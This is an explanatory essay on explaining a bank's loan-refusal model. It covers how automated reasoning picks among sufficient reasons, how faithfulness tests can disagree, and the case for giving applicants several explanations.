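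A low score can be a good reason for a scientist not to draw conclusions about the world from one model. It is a weaker reason to withhold an explanation from a loan applicant, who wants to know about the model the bank used to refuse her. Debt counts in the bank's points table even if it would not count in another model. The comparison may be most useful for finding advice that will still work after the bank updates its model, such as getting a steady job, which would help under both the points table and the alternative rule.

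### What automated reasoning settles

Doran and colleagues hoped that a reasoning engine would give everyone the same explanation. It can if everyone uses the same model, facts and settings. But the program still has to choose among correct reasons, and it may do so in a way that nobody intended.

When a program finds a reason by dropping features one at a time, the result depends on the order in which it tries them. If it goes through the loan table's columns alphabetically, its reason for the refusal is no steady job and high debt. If someone renames the debt column "borrowing", the program tries that column first, and the reason becomes no steady job and no co-signer. The points and the applicant haven't changed, and every run with the same column names gives the same result.

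Automation therefore makes the choice repeatable without making it the only correct one. Repeatability is still valuable because a clerk can't give a friend a kinder reason than a stranger would get, and an auditor can rerun the program with different settings and see which letters change. With human analysts, the auditor would have to ask each one why they chose debt or the co-signer, and the analysts might not know.

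The bank could also write its preference into the program, for instance by having it give priority to facts that applicants can change within a year. That would be a better basis than alphabetical order, but it is a judgement about applicants' needs that the bank can't derive from logic.

### Whether a test could settle the dispute

Analysts who disagree can test whose explanation is more faithful, but the tests can also disagree. Shanklin and colleagues show that three common measures of faithfulness can rank the same two explanations in opposite orders. Two of these measures resemble Yi and colleagues' tests of sufficiency and necessity. *Sufficiency* keeps only the features in the explanation and checks that the model still supports its decision, while *comprehensiveness* removes those features and checks that the support falls.

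The third, infidelity, evaluates attributions by changing the input and comparing the actual change in the score with the change the attributions predict.

The first two conflict even in the loan refusal. Suppose "removing" a feature means replacing it with a random value. One analyst gives only the missing job as the reason, while another also lists the high debt and the long credit history.

| Test | Missing job only | Job, debt and credit history | Preferred explanation |
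|---|---|---|---|
| Chance of refusal with only the chosen facts kept | 87.5% | 100% | The longer one |
| Fall in the chance of refusal with the chosen facts removed | 50 points | 37.5 points | The shorter one |

The longer explanation scores higher on the sufficiency test because high debt and no job together rule out approval. It scores lower on the comprehensiveness test because removing the applicant's long credit history sometimes makes approval less likely. Both results are correct, and repeating the tests wouldn't remove the disagreement.

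Shanklin and colleagues describe eight measures in a common form to locate such conflicts. Each measure compares the original case with altered ones, scores the model's response to each comparison, and combines the scores. The measures are based on different interpretations of what the explanation claims. "No steady job" could mean that the decision depends on the job, that the missing job is enough for a refusal, or that it accounts for the largest share of the decision. The first claim is true of this applicant, the second is false, and the third depends on how the analyst calculates the shares.

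They conclude that analysts share the requirement of faithfulness, but that this requirement is only partly defined. An explanation must be accurate about the model, but analysts can test its accuracy only once they have a definite claim to check. They limit this argument to attributions and selected features, and to tests that compare a model's outputs. An analyst who instead required an explanation to match the model's internal calculation would be disagreeing about what faithfulness means.

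Some explanations are still wrong on their view. If an analyst writes that a co-signer would have got this applicant the loan, running the model once with a co-signer added proves the claim false. But tests can't decide whether to explain the refusal by "no job and high debt" or by "no job and no co-signer", because both combinations guarantee refusal.

### The case for several explanations

Li (2026) argues in *All Explanations are Wrong, But Many Are Useful* for keeping a set of explanations instead of looking for the best one. Like Jacovi and Goldberg, Li expects any simplified explanation to be wrong for some inputs. Li proves that if an explanation is systematically wrong about some group of cases, a shift in the data towards that group can expose the error while the original model still works well.

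Li illustrates the problem with invented credit scores, calculated from four features with a simple formula. Five models learned to predict the scores accurately, but SHAP gave the features somewhat different importances in each model. Recent credit inquiries ranked first and length of credit history second in all five, and the only features that changed places were two with almost equal true importances, 24 and 25. The example supports reporting a range for each importance more than the claim that every explanation is wrong.

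Li's proposed system uses language models to write several explanations of the patterns in a dataset, make predictions from them and revise them when the predictions fail. It then combines the explanations that work about equally well. Li reports that the system predicts customer departures, patient survival and clicks on live video better than rival methods.

This is evidence that several accounts of the data can be useful together. But Li defines a faithful explanation as one that reflects the true relationships in the data, not one that is true of a particular model. An account that improved predictions of who repays could still be wrong about why the bank refused this applicant.

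Her two sufficient reasons are a stronger argument for using more than one explanation, because both are correct. If she read only that she had no steady job and high debt, she might think that clearing the debt would be enough. It wouldn't be, because having no steady job and no co-signer also guarantees refusal. She needs both reasons to see that a steady job is the only single change that would get her the loan, because the missing job is the only fact they share.
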